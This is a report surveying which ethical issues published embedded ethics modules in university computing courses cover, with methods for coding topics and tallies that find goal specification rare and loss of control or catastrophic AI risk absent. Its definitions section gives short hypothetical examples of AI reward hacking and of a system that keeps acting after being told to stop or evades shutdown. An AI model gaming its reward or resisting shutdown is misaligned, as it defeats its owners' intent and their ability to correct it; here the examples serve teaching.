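# Topics covered by published embedded ethics modules in computing courses

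## What embedded ethics modules are and where they are published

An embedded ethics module is a short ethics lesson inside an ordinary computing course. It takes up one or two class sessions, or an assignment, and covers an issue related to the course's technical material, such as privacy in a data systems course or discrimination in a machine learning course. Harvard University began teaching these modules in 2017. Other universities followed, and several now publish their modules for anyone to reuse. These public collections are the main evidence of which ethical issues computing students encounter during their technical training. They can also be used to check whether the modules cover questions that AI safety researchers study, such as how to state an AI system's goals correctly and whether people can keep control of it.

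### Modules and standalone courses

*Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz, Grant and colleagues, 2018) describes how Harvard develops a module. A philosopher, either an advanced doctoral student or a postdoctoral fellow, works with the professor who teaches the computing course. Together they pick a topic on the syllabus that raises an ethical issue, develop case studies for one or two class sessions, and design an assignment. The philosopher leads the sessions. Grosz and colleagues wanted the assignment to count toward the course grade, if only slightly, so that students would not treat the ethics as optional. The Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper, described the typical module as a single ethics lecture in a semester-long course.

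A standalone course has enough time to teach a subject from the beginning, while a module has an hour or two and must start from what the host course has just covered. For example, *CS 690S* (Niekum, 2026) laid out a three-credit course at the University of Massachusetts on AI alignment, the effort to make the objectives and behavior of AI systems fit human values. The class met twice a week for 75 minutes. A topic missing from a university's modules may therefore still have its own course there.

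While teaching two electives that combined computing with ethics, the founders of Harvard's program noticed that even students who cared about ethics lost sight of it once they had a technical design task in front of them. They therefore preferred many small lessons across the degree, so that ethical reasoning would become a habit. Modules also have a practical advantage. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022), a study of the program at Northeastern University, points out that computing degrees have little space for another full course, and a module does not displace one.

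Many computing degrees require no ethics instruction. Dougherty (2026), in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, cites two surveys of degree requirements. In the first, 33% of 250 programs required a standalone computing ethics course. In the second, which also counted ethics teaching embedded in other courses, 55% of 100 US bachelor's programs required some ethics instruction. Because the samples differ, the gap between the two figures does not measure how many programs embed ethics.

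Harvard's program started in spring 2017 with four courses and one graduate student. By spring 2023, it had delivered 125 modules in 47 different courses and reached 9,500 students, according to *Embedded EthiCS*, slides by the program's co-founder (Grosz, 2023). The 125 are deliveries, so a module that ran in three years probably counts three times. *Philosophers and Embedded Ethics* (Basl, Creel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the program now typically runs modules in 24 courses a year. The program's director told the Harvard Gazette that demand from computing faculty had outgrown its capacity, and attributed the change to ChatGPT (*Technically, it's possible. Ethically, it's complicated*, 2025).

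Northeastern started its program in 2019, and Stanford and the University of Toronto started theirs in 2020. Toronto's pilot reached 400 students. The University of Toronto's *U of T initiative encourages computer science students to incorporate ethics* reports that enrollment in computer science courses with modules was more than 8,000 by the 2023–24 academic year, counting students once for each such course they took. Georgetown, the Technion in Israel and the University of Nebraska–Lincoln also have programs.

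### What a repository entry contains

A repository entry is the published record of one module. Harvard's entries follow a two-column template, with the main text on the left and the author's comments on the right. *Moral and Professional Responsibility in Computing* (2023), a short entry by the philosopher Trystan Goetze, includes every field in the template. It records a fall 2022 session of a seminar for new doctoral students.

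The entry opens with the course, its level and its catalog description, then gives the module's topic, its author and the semester in which it ran. The tags, each marked as philosophy or computer science, are moral responsibility, professional responsibility and research ethics. A summary of the session follows, then a field on the module's connection to the course material, where Goetze explained the choice of topic. The seminar included both applied researchers and theorists, and its instructors wanted a topic relevant to both. The module traced the causes of an accident back through the engineering to the underlying theory, which brought in both groups' work.

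The module's goals and key philosophical questions come next. One goal was for students to understand the difference between backward-looking responsibility (who answers for a harm that has happened) and forward-looking responsibility (who has a duty to prevent future harm). Students read an essay by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum on accountability in computing. They also had to find a recent technology scandal in the news and work out who should answer for it. The agenda for the class has eight steps. In the main activity, students received a partial chain of events that ended with an autonomous vehicle killing a pedestrian. They looked for people missing from the chain, then argued over who was responsible and in which sense. The assignment was only a written reflection at the end of class, because the course had no room for another graded task. Under "lessons learned", Goetze noted that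 students were engaged, but that some found the reading dated and the pace slow.

Some of these fields are better evidence of a module's topic than others. A title or tag is the author's label, while the activity and assignment show what students spent their time on. The comments column can be the most revealing, since authors use it to explain why they chose a topic. It can show, for example, how the host course limits what a module can be about. In the comments on *Free Software*, an entry for a course on compilers (programs that translate code into a form a machine can run), Goetze (2023) admitted that "Finding ethical issues connected to compilers isn’t easy!" Goetze chose the ethics of free software because many compilers are free software and no other module covered it.

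The "lessons learned" in an entry are mostly the teacher's impressions, sometimes with comments from a student survey, and they do not measure what anyone learned. Attendance at a published module can also be low. Goetze estimated that fewer than half of the registered students came to the compilers session. The repository is incomplete, too, since Goetze's entry mentions a 2019 version of the module, by a different philosopher, that has no entry. One file can also hold several modules. *Cultivating Moral Imagination with Value Sensitive Design* (Cochran, 2023) documents a full session for Harvard's large introductory course, and the same file contains shorter records of four "mini-modules" from earlier weeks.

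### The public collections

Harvard's collection is the oldest and probably the largest. Explore AI Ethics, a third-party site, copied the list on March 1, 2020, when it had 15 modules under a Creative Commons license that lets anyone reuse them with credit. Dougherty consulted the repository in April 2026 and counted modules from spring 2017 through fall 2023, which suggests that the public record trails the teaching by two years or more. The program was still producing new lessons in late 2025, including one, described in the Harvard Gazette, about a 2023 crash in San Francisco in which a self-driving car dragged an injured pedestrian.

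**Stanford.** In May 2026, the Stanford Embedded Ethics site had 43 entries from 12 courses. Its entries are smaller than Harvard's, with a lecture and its assignment often listed separately. Lectures run from ten minutes to two 45-minute sessions. Each entry has a short description and tags instead of the long template. Stanford HAI's *Teaching Responsible Computer Science* (2023) announced the site when it was new, and it appears to be still growing. One lecture, for product managers, covers agentic AI systems, software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf.

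The University of Toronto publishes eight modules for first-year to fourth-year courses, each taking two hours of class time. Teachers may adapt them for noncommercial use if they give credit and share the result on the same terms. The modules were last modified between December 2021 and March 2024, half of them within three days in March 2024, so the collection seems to have been inactive for some time.

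Pairs of students in an ethics and robotics course at Carnegie Mellon University designed the modules in *Ethics and Robotics Module Projects* for other computing courses. The page lists 11 courses and has materials for nine. Some of the modules are thorough. *Ethics Module* (Dabhi and Goel, 2021) includes objectives, readings, a timed outline, slides and an assignment for a course on reinforcement learning (the training of AI systems by reward). But the organizers only hoped that instructors would use the modules in later semesters, so the collection is better evidence of what students thought worth teaching in 2021 than of what anyone taught.

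MIT publishes case studies and assignments that teachers can fit into many courses. It commissions the cases and has them peer-reviewed. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Autonomous Systems and Robotics* (2026), one page of the collection, lists six cases, including ones on autonomous weapons and emotional attachment to AI companions. MIT maintains the collection, with MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.170 Software Studio* (2025) labeled spring 2025 and the robotics page labeled spring 2026. A new label does not mean new content, though, as the latest robotics case dates from winter 2024.

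Bemidji State University in Minnesota published *Module Evaluations*, for which a panel of experts assessed more than forty modules, including ones from other programs, to tell instructors what to consider before adopting one. The Mozilla Foundation funded the work and also keeps a library of modules from several universities. Bemidji State invites teachers to use its materials in their own courses. Its index sorts modules by curriculum area and repeats those that fit more than one, so a module on lethal autonomous weapons appears three times. The index follows curriculum guidelines from 2013, includes several titles about COVID-19, and shows no sign of recent additions.

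### Three safety topics

*Goal specification* is the task of stating what an AI system should pursue so that pursuing it produces what its designers want. For example, the makers of a robot vacuum cleaner want a clean floor, but cleanliness is hard to score, so during training they score the amount of dust it picks up. This scoring rule is the reward function, and the amount of dust is a proxy measure, a quantity that stands in for what the makers want. A vacuum that learned to tip out its dust and collect it again would earn a high score and leave the floor dirty. Researchers call this reward hacking.

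*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or oversee an AI system. A small example would be a purchasing program that keeps ordering stock after the shopkeeper tells it to stop, and nobody in the shop knows how to shut it off. Safety researchers worry about a system capable enough to get around the people trying to shut it off.

*Catastrophic AI risk* is the risk that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, societal collapse or human extinction. An example would be an AI-directed attack that kept a continent's power off for months, causing water supplies and hospitals to fail too.

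The three don't always occur together. The owner of the badly specified vacuum can still unplug it. The runaway purchasing program might only fill a storeroom. A catastrophe could come from people deliberately misusing a system they control.

The people who run embedded ethics programs are familiar with AI safety and catastrophic risk. The University of Toronto lists AI safety first among the public concerns behind its program. At a March 2023 conference on embedded ethics at Stanford, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar urged the audience to work through specific scenarios, including pathways to catastrophic risk.

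Fairness questions concern how a system's benefits and mistakes are distributed among people, as when a hiring program rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men. Privacy questions concern who may collect or infer what about whom. People asking either kind of question usually assume that the system does roughly what its owner built it to do and that the owner could change it quickly. Goal specification concerns cases where the system doesn't do what its owner meant it to do, and loss of control concerns cases where the owner can't readily change it. Catastrophic risk differs mainly in scale, because the harm could be too large for anyone to compensate the victims or fix the system afterward.

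Module topics sometimes overlap. In *Reward functions and Ethical Implications* (Donohue, 2023), Harvard students considered how to write a reward function for a program that sets ride prices, with the interests of the least well-off in mind. The exercise is about both fairness and what the program should pursue.

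## How to count the topics

Donohue's ride-price exercise could be counted under fairness, goal specification or both, so two people counting the topics in Harvard's repository could reach different totals without either making a mistake. A survey needs rules for such cases and needs to publish them with its totals. Researchers usually put these rules in a codebook, a list of codes with a definition for each.

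*Teaching Ethics in Computing* (Brown, Xie and colleagues, 2024) uses a codebook to review 100 papers about ethics teaching in computing courses. Most of the codes concern teaching methods, such as whether students handed in written work, so the results don't show which topics are common. The procedure is still a good model for a survey of modules because the paper describes each step, including the ones that took judgment.

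### Choosing the unit

The first decision is whether to count by course, module, lecture or assignment. Fiesler, Garrett and Beard (2019) analyzed syllabi in *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics*, so their unit was the course. That suits standalone ethics courses, where the syllabus lists most of what students will cover. It suits modules less well, because the same course can have a different module from one year to the next. Embedded EthiCS @ Harvard (2023) notes that earlier modules for CS 1, an introductory course, focused on privacy, while the newer one is on algorithmic fairness. A survey that recorded only one topic per course would omit either privacy or algorithmic fairness.

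Counting smaller units, such as individual lectures and assignments, can give a single course too much weight. On the Stanford Embedded Ethics site, where a lecture and its assignment often count as two entries, nine of the 43 entries (21%) come from one course on the principles of AI. The reinforcement learning course has a single entry, a pair of lectures on value alignment (making AI systems fit human values). It accounts for 2% of the entries but 8% of the courses (one of 12). A survey should state whether its percentages are shares of the published material or of the courses.

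Even "module" can be ambiguous. The University of Toronto lists *Contact Tracing* as one entry with two parts, each with its own slides, worksheets and homework. According to Toronto's *Publications and Presentations*, the developers also published the parts as separate modules in an Association for Computing Machinery teaching collection in November 2023. Counting them separately would give Toronto nine modules and double its number of privacy modules. The simplest rule is to follow each program's own list and note the exceptions.

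### Defining the codes

A definition should be specific enough for a second person to apply it without asking the first what it means. Five codes are enough for Toronto's modules:

- **Fairness:** who gets a system's benefits, burdens and mistakes.
- **Privacy:** who may learn what about whom.
- **Accessibility:** whether people with disabilities can use a system.
- **Manipulation:** whether a design influences people by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses.
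- **Goal specification:** whether a system pursues what its designers want.

The last code needs a strict and a broad definition. Under the strict definition, students must examine the objective of an AI system, such as a reward function or a proxy measure, and ask whether it matches what people want from the system. Under the broad one, students need only question how someone turned a real problem into a computational one, whether or not AI is involved. The strict definition is closer to what safety researchers study, while the broad one includes a good deal of ordinary software design.

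Authors don't apply the programs' own tags consistently, so the tags are not a reliable way to count topics, though using them would save time. *Ethics of Algorithms for Resource Allocation* (Coyne, Kush and Shah) uses the ethics tag "distributive justice" for a Toronto module in which students model vaccine distribution as a flow through a network. *How can we design models that allocate goods and services fairly* (Wade, 2023) applies similar mathematics to hospital beds in a Harvard module, but has the tag "fairness" as well. A search for "fairness" would find only Wade's module. Some tags also look like copying errors. Stanford's entry "Large Language Models" is about chatbots' vulnerabilities, but it has exactly the same tags as the entry on information retrieval, including "search engines". All seven entries from Stanford's course on human-computer interaction have an accessibility tag,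 although two of them share an identical description about the values that a product encodes.

The codebook also has to specify how much attention a topic needs before it counts. Brown and colleagues applied a code even when a paper mentioned a topic only briefly or vaguely. Under that rule, a 70-minute Stanford lecture called "AI & Society" would count toward goal specification, because one of the eight points in its summary mentions reward hacking. It would not count if the rule required a discussion, reading or assignment on the topic. For a rare topic, it makes sense to count both ways, since the looser count gives an upper limit on how many published entries include the topic and the stricter count shows how often students worked on it.

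The surveyor also has to decide whether to give each module one code or several. With one code, the surveyor has to pick the main topic, and the shares add up to 100%. With several, secondary topics are also counted, but the shares add up to more than 100%. Brown and colleagues used both methods. They allowed several codes for teaching strategy, since one class can include a reading, a discussion and an essay, but only one for questions such as whether a paper gave a definition of ethics.

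Most codebooks need revision. Two members of Brown's team read ten varied papers and drafted 21 codes. After further changes, Brown and Xie separately coded five randomly chosen papers, compared their results and revised the definitions. After repeating this with five more papers, they judged the codebook stable, with 34 codes in 12 groups. They then recoded the early papers so that the final definitions applied to every paper.

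### Coding and checking agreement

A coder should work from the full materials wherever they exist: the slides, lesson plan, readings and assignment. Titles are a poor substitute. Toronto and Harvard each have a module called "The Ethics of Data Visualization". In the Toronto module, by Coyne and Nobre, students rank charts by how manipulative they are and redesign one to make it less so. Dishaw (2023) tagged the Harvard module "stereotypes" and "harm". Titles can also change between the repository and the classroom. Toronto lists a module as "Bias in Image Understanding Algorithms", but one set of its slides is titled *Datasets and Image Understanding*, which a search for "bias" would miss.

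It helps to record the passage that justifies each code. Brown and Xie attached every code to a sentence or paragraph, so they could compare their evidence when they disagreed.

A second person should then code a random sample without seeing the first person's choices. For a rare topic, the percentage of modules on which the two agree is misleadingly high. Suppose two coders read 40 modules and mark whether each one covers goal specification. Both mark yes on 2 modules and no on 34. They disagree on the other 4, with each coder marking yes on 2 that the other marked no. They agree on 36 of the 40 modules, or 90%, but on only 2 of the 6 that at least one of them marked yes.

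Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Each coder marked yes on 4 of the 40 modules, or 10%. If they had marked modules at random at that rate, both would have marked yes on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% and no on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so they would have agreed on 82% by chance. They actually agreed on 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

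Now suppose the same coders look for fairness, which is much more common. Both mark yes on 18 modules and no on 18, and each again marks yes alone on 2 others. Observed agreement is still 90%. But each coder marks yes half the time, so chance agreement is only 50%, and kappa is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. The coders disagree on the same number of modules in both cases, but their count of fairness modules is much more reliable than their count of goal specification modules.

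When a survey allows several codes per module, each code needs its own kappa. Kappa is undefined for a topic that neither coder finds, because observed and chance agreement are both 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. For a topic as rare as loss of control, the survey may only be able to report that two people looked and found nothing, and to list the nearest misses so that readers can judge them. A random sample can easily contain no relevant modules, so the second coder should also read every module that the first one marked or had doubts about. Those extra modules should be left out of the kappa calculation because they were not chosen at random.

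Brown and Xie both coded every paper, in batches of ten, and discussed each difference until they agreed on all 100. They did not report a kappa, so readers can't tell how often they differed before discussion or how clear the definitions were. Anyone surveying modules can calculate kappa from the first round of codes and then resolve the differences, which gives both a measure of initial agreement and a single set of counts.

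### Toronto's eight modules

The University of Toronto's *Modules* lists eight modules, few enough to work through in full. Three are from fourth-year courses and only one is from an introductory course.

Fairness is the main topic of two modules. In the image module, by Coyne, Taati and Lindell, students build simple classifiers, find that making them more accurate for one group can lower overall accuracy, and discuss when that loss is worth accepting. In the resource allocation module, students work out how to send vaccines from warehouses to different countries and discuss whether their answer respects each party's legitimate claims.

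Three modules fit best under manipulation. One is the data visualization module. Another, *Addiction and Computer Game Design* by Coyne and Engels, starts as an ordinary lecture on making games compelling, but then a philosopher planted in the audience interrupts to ask whether the techniques are about fun or addiction. In the third, *Anthropomorphization in Natural Language Processing* by Coyne, Penn and Hirst, students study what makes a chatbot seem human and when that deceives or exploits its users. The case studies are Replika, a companion chatbot, and customer service bots that run on Google Duplex, a system that talks to people by phone.

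The contact tracing module is about privacy, since students learn that other people can sometimes infer private information from a system meant to track disease. In *Disability and Software Accessibility* by Coyne and Shorser, students add an accessibility report to their final project. They also use ideas from distributive justice to explain why developers have a duty to make software accessible, so the module gets a second code for fairness. The remaining module, *Recommender System Objectives* by Coyne and Grosse, is about what a recommender system should optimize, which meets the strict definition of goal specification. It gets a second code because students also consider whether such systems manipulate people.

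| Module | Main code | Second code | Goal specification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game addiction | Manipulation | None | Borderline under the broad definition |
| Anthropomorphization | Manipulation | None | No |
| Image bias | Fairness | None | No |
| Contact tracing | Privacy | None | No |
| Accessibility | Accessibility | Fairness | No |
| Resource allocation | Fairness | Goal specification (broad definition only) | Broad definition only |
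| Recommender objectives | Goal specification | Manipulation | Both definitions |
| Data visualization | Manipulation | None | No |

The totals depend on the rules:

| Code | One code per module | Several codes, strict definition | Several codes, broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 3 (37.5%) | 4 (50%) | 4 (50%) |
| Fairness | 2 (25%) | 3 (37.5%) | 3 (37.5%) |
| Goal specification | 1 (12.5%) | 1 (12.5%) | 2 (25%) |
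| Privacy | 1 (12.5%) | 1 (12.5%) | 1 (12.5%) |
| Accessibility | 1 (12.5%) | 1 (12.5%) | 1 (12.5%) |

Allowing several codes per module adds one module each to manipulation and fairness and doesn't change the count for goal specification. The broad definition of goal specification raises its count from one module to two, because students in the resource allocation module discuss whether the constraints they were given were appropriate. The game module is harder to classify. Its students ask whether techniques intended to produce fun also produce addiction, which is a mismatch between a design and its purpose, but the summary describes no stated objective for them to examine. Counting it would bring goal specification to three of the eight modules, the same as fairness.

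The choice of main code is also debatable. Coyne and colleagues wanted students of resource allocation to learn that formulating a problem matters as much ethically as solving it. A surveyor who used the broad definition and considered this the main lesson would code the module as goal specification, even if each module got only one code. Goal specification would then have two modules and fairness one, the reverse of the first column.

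Suppose one coder uses the strict definition and another uses the broad one and includes the game module. Even if both apply their definitions perfectly, they agree about goal specification on only six of the eight modules, which gives a kappa of only 0.38. Low agreement can therefore result from a vague codebook even when the coders are careful.

The codes in the table come from one coder's single reading of Toronto's public pages, and some are better supported than others. The pages for the game, anthropomorphization and data visualization modules contain only a summary, with materials marked "coming soon." These are the only three modules with manipulation as their main code, so the largest category has the least evidence.

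### What the repositories leave out

Toronto has taught more modules than it lists. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Embedded Ethics Education Initiative* describes a databases lesson in which students discuss when to grant a user's request to delete data, and Shah's *Embedded EthiCS Module* is a set of slides on algorithmic fairness for another Toronto course. Adding these two unlisted modules would bring the total to ten, with two on privacy and three on fairness, and would lower goal specification's share from 12.5% to 10% under the one-code rule. The University of Toronto's *Other Efforts* lists three more modules that run outside computer science, two of them on manipulation in maps and data visualizations. The codebook would also need to specify whether those belong in a survey of computing courses.

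A program's publicity can mention topics that its module entries don't. In its announcement about the program, the University of Toronto said that students grapple with AI safety and misinformation, but no listed module has either topic in its title. "AI safety" might refer to the recommender module, an unlisted module, or the program's general aims.

Entries also fall behind the teaching. Toronto last modified its recommender entry in April 2022, but Kainth's lecture slides show the module still running in summer 2026, so an old date doesn't mean that a module has ended. Its content may have changed, though. In slides from 2026, Coyne, Penn and Hirst told students that the second anthropomorphization class would cover intimacy and the impersonation of human beings. An earlier, undated version listed a class on particular design techniques and deception. Both versions would get the same code,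 so the change in detail doesn't affect the count in this case.

The lag may be more serious at Harvard, where the public entries that Dougherty found stop in fall 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release. Grosz (2026) said in a March 30 talk, *AI Impacts on Post-Secondary Tech Education*, that many more materials were coming soon. Any rise in interest in AI safety since 2023 could be missing from the repository because nobody has posted the newer modules.

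A count of modules also doesn't measure how many students encountered a topic. Toronto's contact tracing module and its image module each count as one, but the first is part of an introductory course and probably reaches far more students than the second, which is part of a specialized fourth-year course.

Harvard's CS 182, an undergraduate course on AI, is the clearest case of undercounting. Wells's *Thinking Responsibly About AI Systems* describes its 2021–22 module, which is tagged with responsibility, stakeholders, respect, justice and artificial intelligence. Students spent the session on the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, an algorithm that estimates the risk of child abuse or neglect to help officials decide whether to investigate a family. They worked out whom the tool affects and how, and which choices about data, design and deployment could improve it. A reasonable coder would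 file the module under responsibility, perhaps with fairness as a second code.

Wells mentioned in the comments column that the course had already had two ethics-related lectures, on fairness and value alignment. Students had discussed discriminatory loan systems, self-driving cars and COMPAS, software that courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Wells therefore designed the module to give students more general tools instead of focusing on particular problems. Wells may have left out value alignment partly because the course had just covered it.

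The comment doesn't include the length of those lectures, who taught them or what students learned about value alignment, so they may not have been embedded ethics modules. It is best to leave the module's code unchanged and record the lectures in a separate column for other ethics teaching in the same course. That keeps the count of modules accurate while still showing that the course covered the subject.

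The same entry could also cause an overcount. CS 182 had no ethics assignment that year, but Wells suggested a future one in which students might analyze self-driving cars or lethal autonomous weapons. A keyword search for "weapons" would find the entry, although the recorded session was not about weapons.

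## Which issues and which courses dominate

Fairness is the most common issue across the Harvard and Stanford collections combined, though it ties with privacy at Harvard and with values in design at Stanford. One Stanford entry is mainly about goal specification, but neither collection has an entry mainly about loss of control or catastrophic AI risk.

### Tallies for Harvard and Stanford

The Harvard tally covers the 15 modules that Explore AI Ethics listed in March 2020, coded by title and host course. The Stanford tally covers the 43 entries on the Stanford Embedded Ethics site in May 2026, coded by their descriptions. Each entry gets one code for its main issue, and entries that cover several issues about equally are counted in a separate row. Entries count as goal specification only if they meet its strict definition, and those that meet only the broad one count as problem formulation.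 The last column shows how many of Stanford's 12 courses have at least one entry with that code.

| Main issue | Harvard modules, 2020 | Stanford entries, 2026 | Stanford courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and discrimination | 3 (20%) | 8 (19%) | 4 |
| Values in design and value conflicts | 0 | 8 (19%) | 4 |
| Privacy | 3 (20%) | 2 (5%) | 2 |
| Security | 2 (13%) | 3 (7%) | 2 |
| Reliability of software | 2 (13%) | 3 (7%) | 1 |
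| Accessibility and inclusion | 2 (13%) | 3 (7%) | 1 |
| Online speech and toxic content | 1 (7%) | 1 (2%) | 1 |
| Transparency and openness | 1 (7%) | 1 (2%) | 1 |
| Work | 1 (7%) | 0 | 0 |
| Problem formulation | 0 | 2 (5%) | 1 |
| Trust | 0 | 2 (5%) | 1 |
| Climate change | 0 | 2 (5%) | 2 |
| Several issues | 0 | 7 (16%) | 3 |
| Goal specification | 0 | 1 (2%) | 1 |
| Loss of control | 0 | 0 | 0 |
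| Catastrophic AI risk | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some of these codes are debatable. Harvard's module on ASCII and Unicode, two standards for storing written characters as numbers, counts as inclusion because its title refers to the representation of natural languages. Another coder might call that fairness, which would put fairness ahead of privacy by four modules to three. Stanford's "Residency Hours Scheduling" counts as fairness. Students in that assignment consider which constraints to drop from a schedule that can't meet them all. A coder who focused on the constraints could move the entry to problem formulation, leaving fairness with seven. Neither change would affect the three safety topics.

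In the eight Stanford entries on values, students mostly consider which values a product or decision reflects and what to do when values conflict. Four of the eight come from the course on human-computer interaction. This topic overlaps with goal specification, since both concern what a system is for. But students usually examine a product that people design and control directly, such as a prototype app, and they don't study AI systems that could learn to pursue something their designers never intended.

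Privacy is seldom the main issue in Stanford's entries, which makes it look rare, but the entries' tags suggest that it comes up nearly as often as fairness. Ten entries have a privacy tag, including both entries on trust in operating systems and a lecture on algorithms for hiring, and twelve have a tag for fairness or bias, though the tags are unreliable.

Judging by their tags, Stanford's modules on AI are often about fairness or bias. Of the 14 entries tagged for artificial intelligence or machine learning, eight are also tagged for fairness or bias, compared with four of the other 29. The six AI entries without a fairness or bias tag cover value alignment, open-source models, self-driving cars, sea level rise, the scheduling problem and AI's effects on society in general.

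The reliability entries are closest to safety in the everyday sense. Students in Stanford's introductory systems course study the failed launch of an Ariane 5 rocket and the Therac-25, a medical device that delivered lethal doses of radiation because of a software fault. In both cases, the engineers knew what the software was supposed to do but the software failed to do it, so the problem was not goal specification.

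### The courses that have modules

| Type of course | Harvard modules, 2020 | Stanford entries, 2026 | Stanford courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, machine learning, language processing and robotics | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Systems, data systems and security | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Design and human-computer interaction | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Algorithms and probability | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Introductory computing and programming languages | 2 | 4 | 1 |
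| Networks, and economics with computing | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Theory of computation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In 2020, Harvard had twice as many modules in systems courses as in AI courses. Stanford's 2026 list reverses that ratio, with 14 entries from AI courses and seven from systems courses. The reversal could reflect the six years between the lists, or just a difference between the universities. It also depends on counting entries rather than courses, because nine of Stanford's 14 AI entries come from a single course.

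The host course largely determines the issue. Two of Harvard's three privacy modules were in courses on data systems, and both security modules were in courses on cloud computing or systems security. At Stanford, all three reliability entries come from the introductory systems course and both trust entries from the operating systems course. Current events also influence the choice of issue. Harvard Embedded EthiCS (2024) called racial bias in algorithms a timely topic for a 2022–23 data science module because a biased healthcare algorithm and others like it were in wide use.

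Dougherty, a computer scientist at the US Military Academy, sorted Harvard's published modules from 2017 to 2023 by the main subfield of the host course. Every major subfield of undergraduate computing had at least one module except the theory of computation, the study of what computers can compute in principle and how much time or memory a problem needs. The most closely related modules were in courses on cryptography, algorithms and matching mechanisms, and none used the standard material of a theory course.

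The result depends partly on what counts as theory. Grosz's slides, which Stanford HAI (2023) hosts, label one of the program's first four courses "networks (theory)". Dougherty counts a course as theory only if a substantial part of it covers automata, formal languages, computability or complexity. Dougherty also argues that theory courses should teach ethics, so the gap supports the paper's case. But Stanford's 12 courses show the same gap, and theory courses are also absent from the syllabi that Fiesler and colleagues collected.

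Safety topics fit most naturally in AI courses, which already have modules, so the missing theory courses don't explain why these topics are rare. In the 2020 list, Harvard's machine learning module covered discrimination, its language processing module covered stereotypes, and its robotics module covered work.

Harvard's later entries for AI courses also lean toward fairness and justice, though the two examples here are not a full count. *Facial Recognition* (Donohue, 2023) describes a fall 2021 module in a graduate computer vision course on when, where and on whom to use facial recognition. Its tags include justice and social good. *Value Sensitive Design for AI4SI* (Pope, 2023) describes a fall 2022 module for a course on using AI for social benefit, and its tags include responsibility and fairness. Donohue's ride-price exercise, which concerns a reward function, shows that at least one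 Harvard module from this period was closer to goal specification.

### Wider studies of ethics teaching

Researchers have studied the content of ethics courses, the published research on teaching ethics, and the requirements for computing degrees. Only some of these studies cover embedded ethics modules.

Fiesler and colleagues analyzed 115 technology ethics syllabi that educators submitted. They presented the analysis at a 2020 conference, so it describes teaching before ChatGPT. *'Do I Have to Take This Class?'* (Weichert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the results. Computing departments offered or cross-listed 58% of the courses. Most courses had units on law and policy, privacy and surveillance, philosophy, and inequality, justice and human rights. Among courses devoted to one subject, AI was the most common.

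These shares are for standalone courses, so they can't be compared directly with the shares of modules, but the ranking is still informative. Law and policy is near the top for courses but is not the main issue of any module in the Harvard and Stanford tallies. Stanford has a "policy/regulation" tag, but it appears on entries mainly about something else, such as medical software or open models. Law may be absent as a main issue because few computing courses teach it, so a module on it would have little to build on. *Multiple Approaches for Teaching Responsible Computing* (Doore, Trim and colleagues, 2025) lists the effects of algorithms on society and the environment as another frequent category in the syllabi. A category that broad could include loss of control or catastrophic risk, but its total wouldn't show how often courses discussed either.

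Brown and colleagues searched 12,844 publications from six Association for Computing Machinery conferences and journals on computing education for "ethics" and related words. They found 592 papers, 100 of which described a specific example of teaching ethics to students beyond secondary school. The earliest dates from 1983, and the search ended in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nearly half of the papers appeared in the last five years of that period.

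Thirty-two of the papers in the review described standalone courses. Among papers on embedded teaching, 35 described ethics in several parts of a technical course, 26 in a single part, and 17 across several courses. A paper could fall into more than one group. The review did not count how often each issue appeared. Only 41 papers explained what "ethics" meant, and their explanations ranged from moral theories to privacy law and hacking. One robotics paper included moral responsibility for the decisions of autonomous systems, such as those made on the battlefield.

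Dougherty cites the review by Brown and colleagues as evidence that ethics teaching is concentrated in machine learning, data science, human-computer interaction, software engineering and introductory programming. The review's own list of undergraduate courses by subject is more mixed, with five papers on security, four on software engineering, three on design and two on AI. The list may be incomplete, but it gives little support for the idea that AI dominated the published research before 2022. Dougherty also cites a 2019 study by Saltz and colleagues, in which only 12% of technical machine learning courses had any ethics content.

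Weichert and colleagues found that 33% of bachelor's programs require a standalone ethics course. They read the degree requirements of programs in 33 countries, at 148 universities from a ranking of the world's top 200 for computer science and 102 other US research universities. Another 6% of the programs let students use such a course to meet a specific requirement, 15% offered one only as an elective, and 46% offered none. In the US, 45% of public universities and 26% of private ones required a course, compared with 24% of universities elsewhere.

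The study excluded ethics lessons inside technical courses, so a university that taught ethics only through modules would count as offering no ethics course. The exclusion may matter most at highly ranked universities. Among US universities in the top 200, those that required a standalone course had an average rank of 120, while those that offered none averaged 65. The figures don't show whether the second group used modules instead.

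Barkhuff and Zegura (2026), in *Mapping Required Ethics Education in Computer Science*, found that 55% of US programs require ethics in some form, standalone or embedded. They sampled randomly from all four-year public and nonprofit colleges, including the small colleges that earlier studies often left out. Accreditation and a university's research classification were strongly associated with having a requirement.

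Earlier research that counted only standalone courses found similar levels. Doore and colleagues report that Richard Blumenthal examined the catalogs of 500 US programs in 2021 and found that 52% required a course on technology and ethics, including 7% where the philosophy department taught it. The gap between 52% and 55% doesn't show how many programs rely on modules, partly because a catalog may list a required course without mentioning that one of its lectures covers ethics.

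Students in another sample had far more exposure to ethics teaching. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of how computing students in Canada and the US search for jobs, checked degree requirements at the universities with more than one respondent. Of these, 56% required a standalone ethics course, and all but one of the rest used mandatory modules. The sample depends on which students answered the survey, so it doesn't represent computing programs in general. The researchers also read ethics syllabi from the six universities with the most respondents, which covered professional conduct and wider responsibility to society. Several used past industry scandals as cases.

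### What changed after ChatGPT

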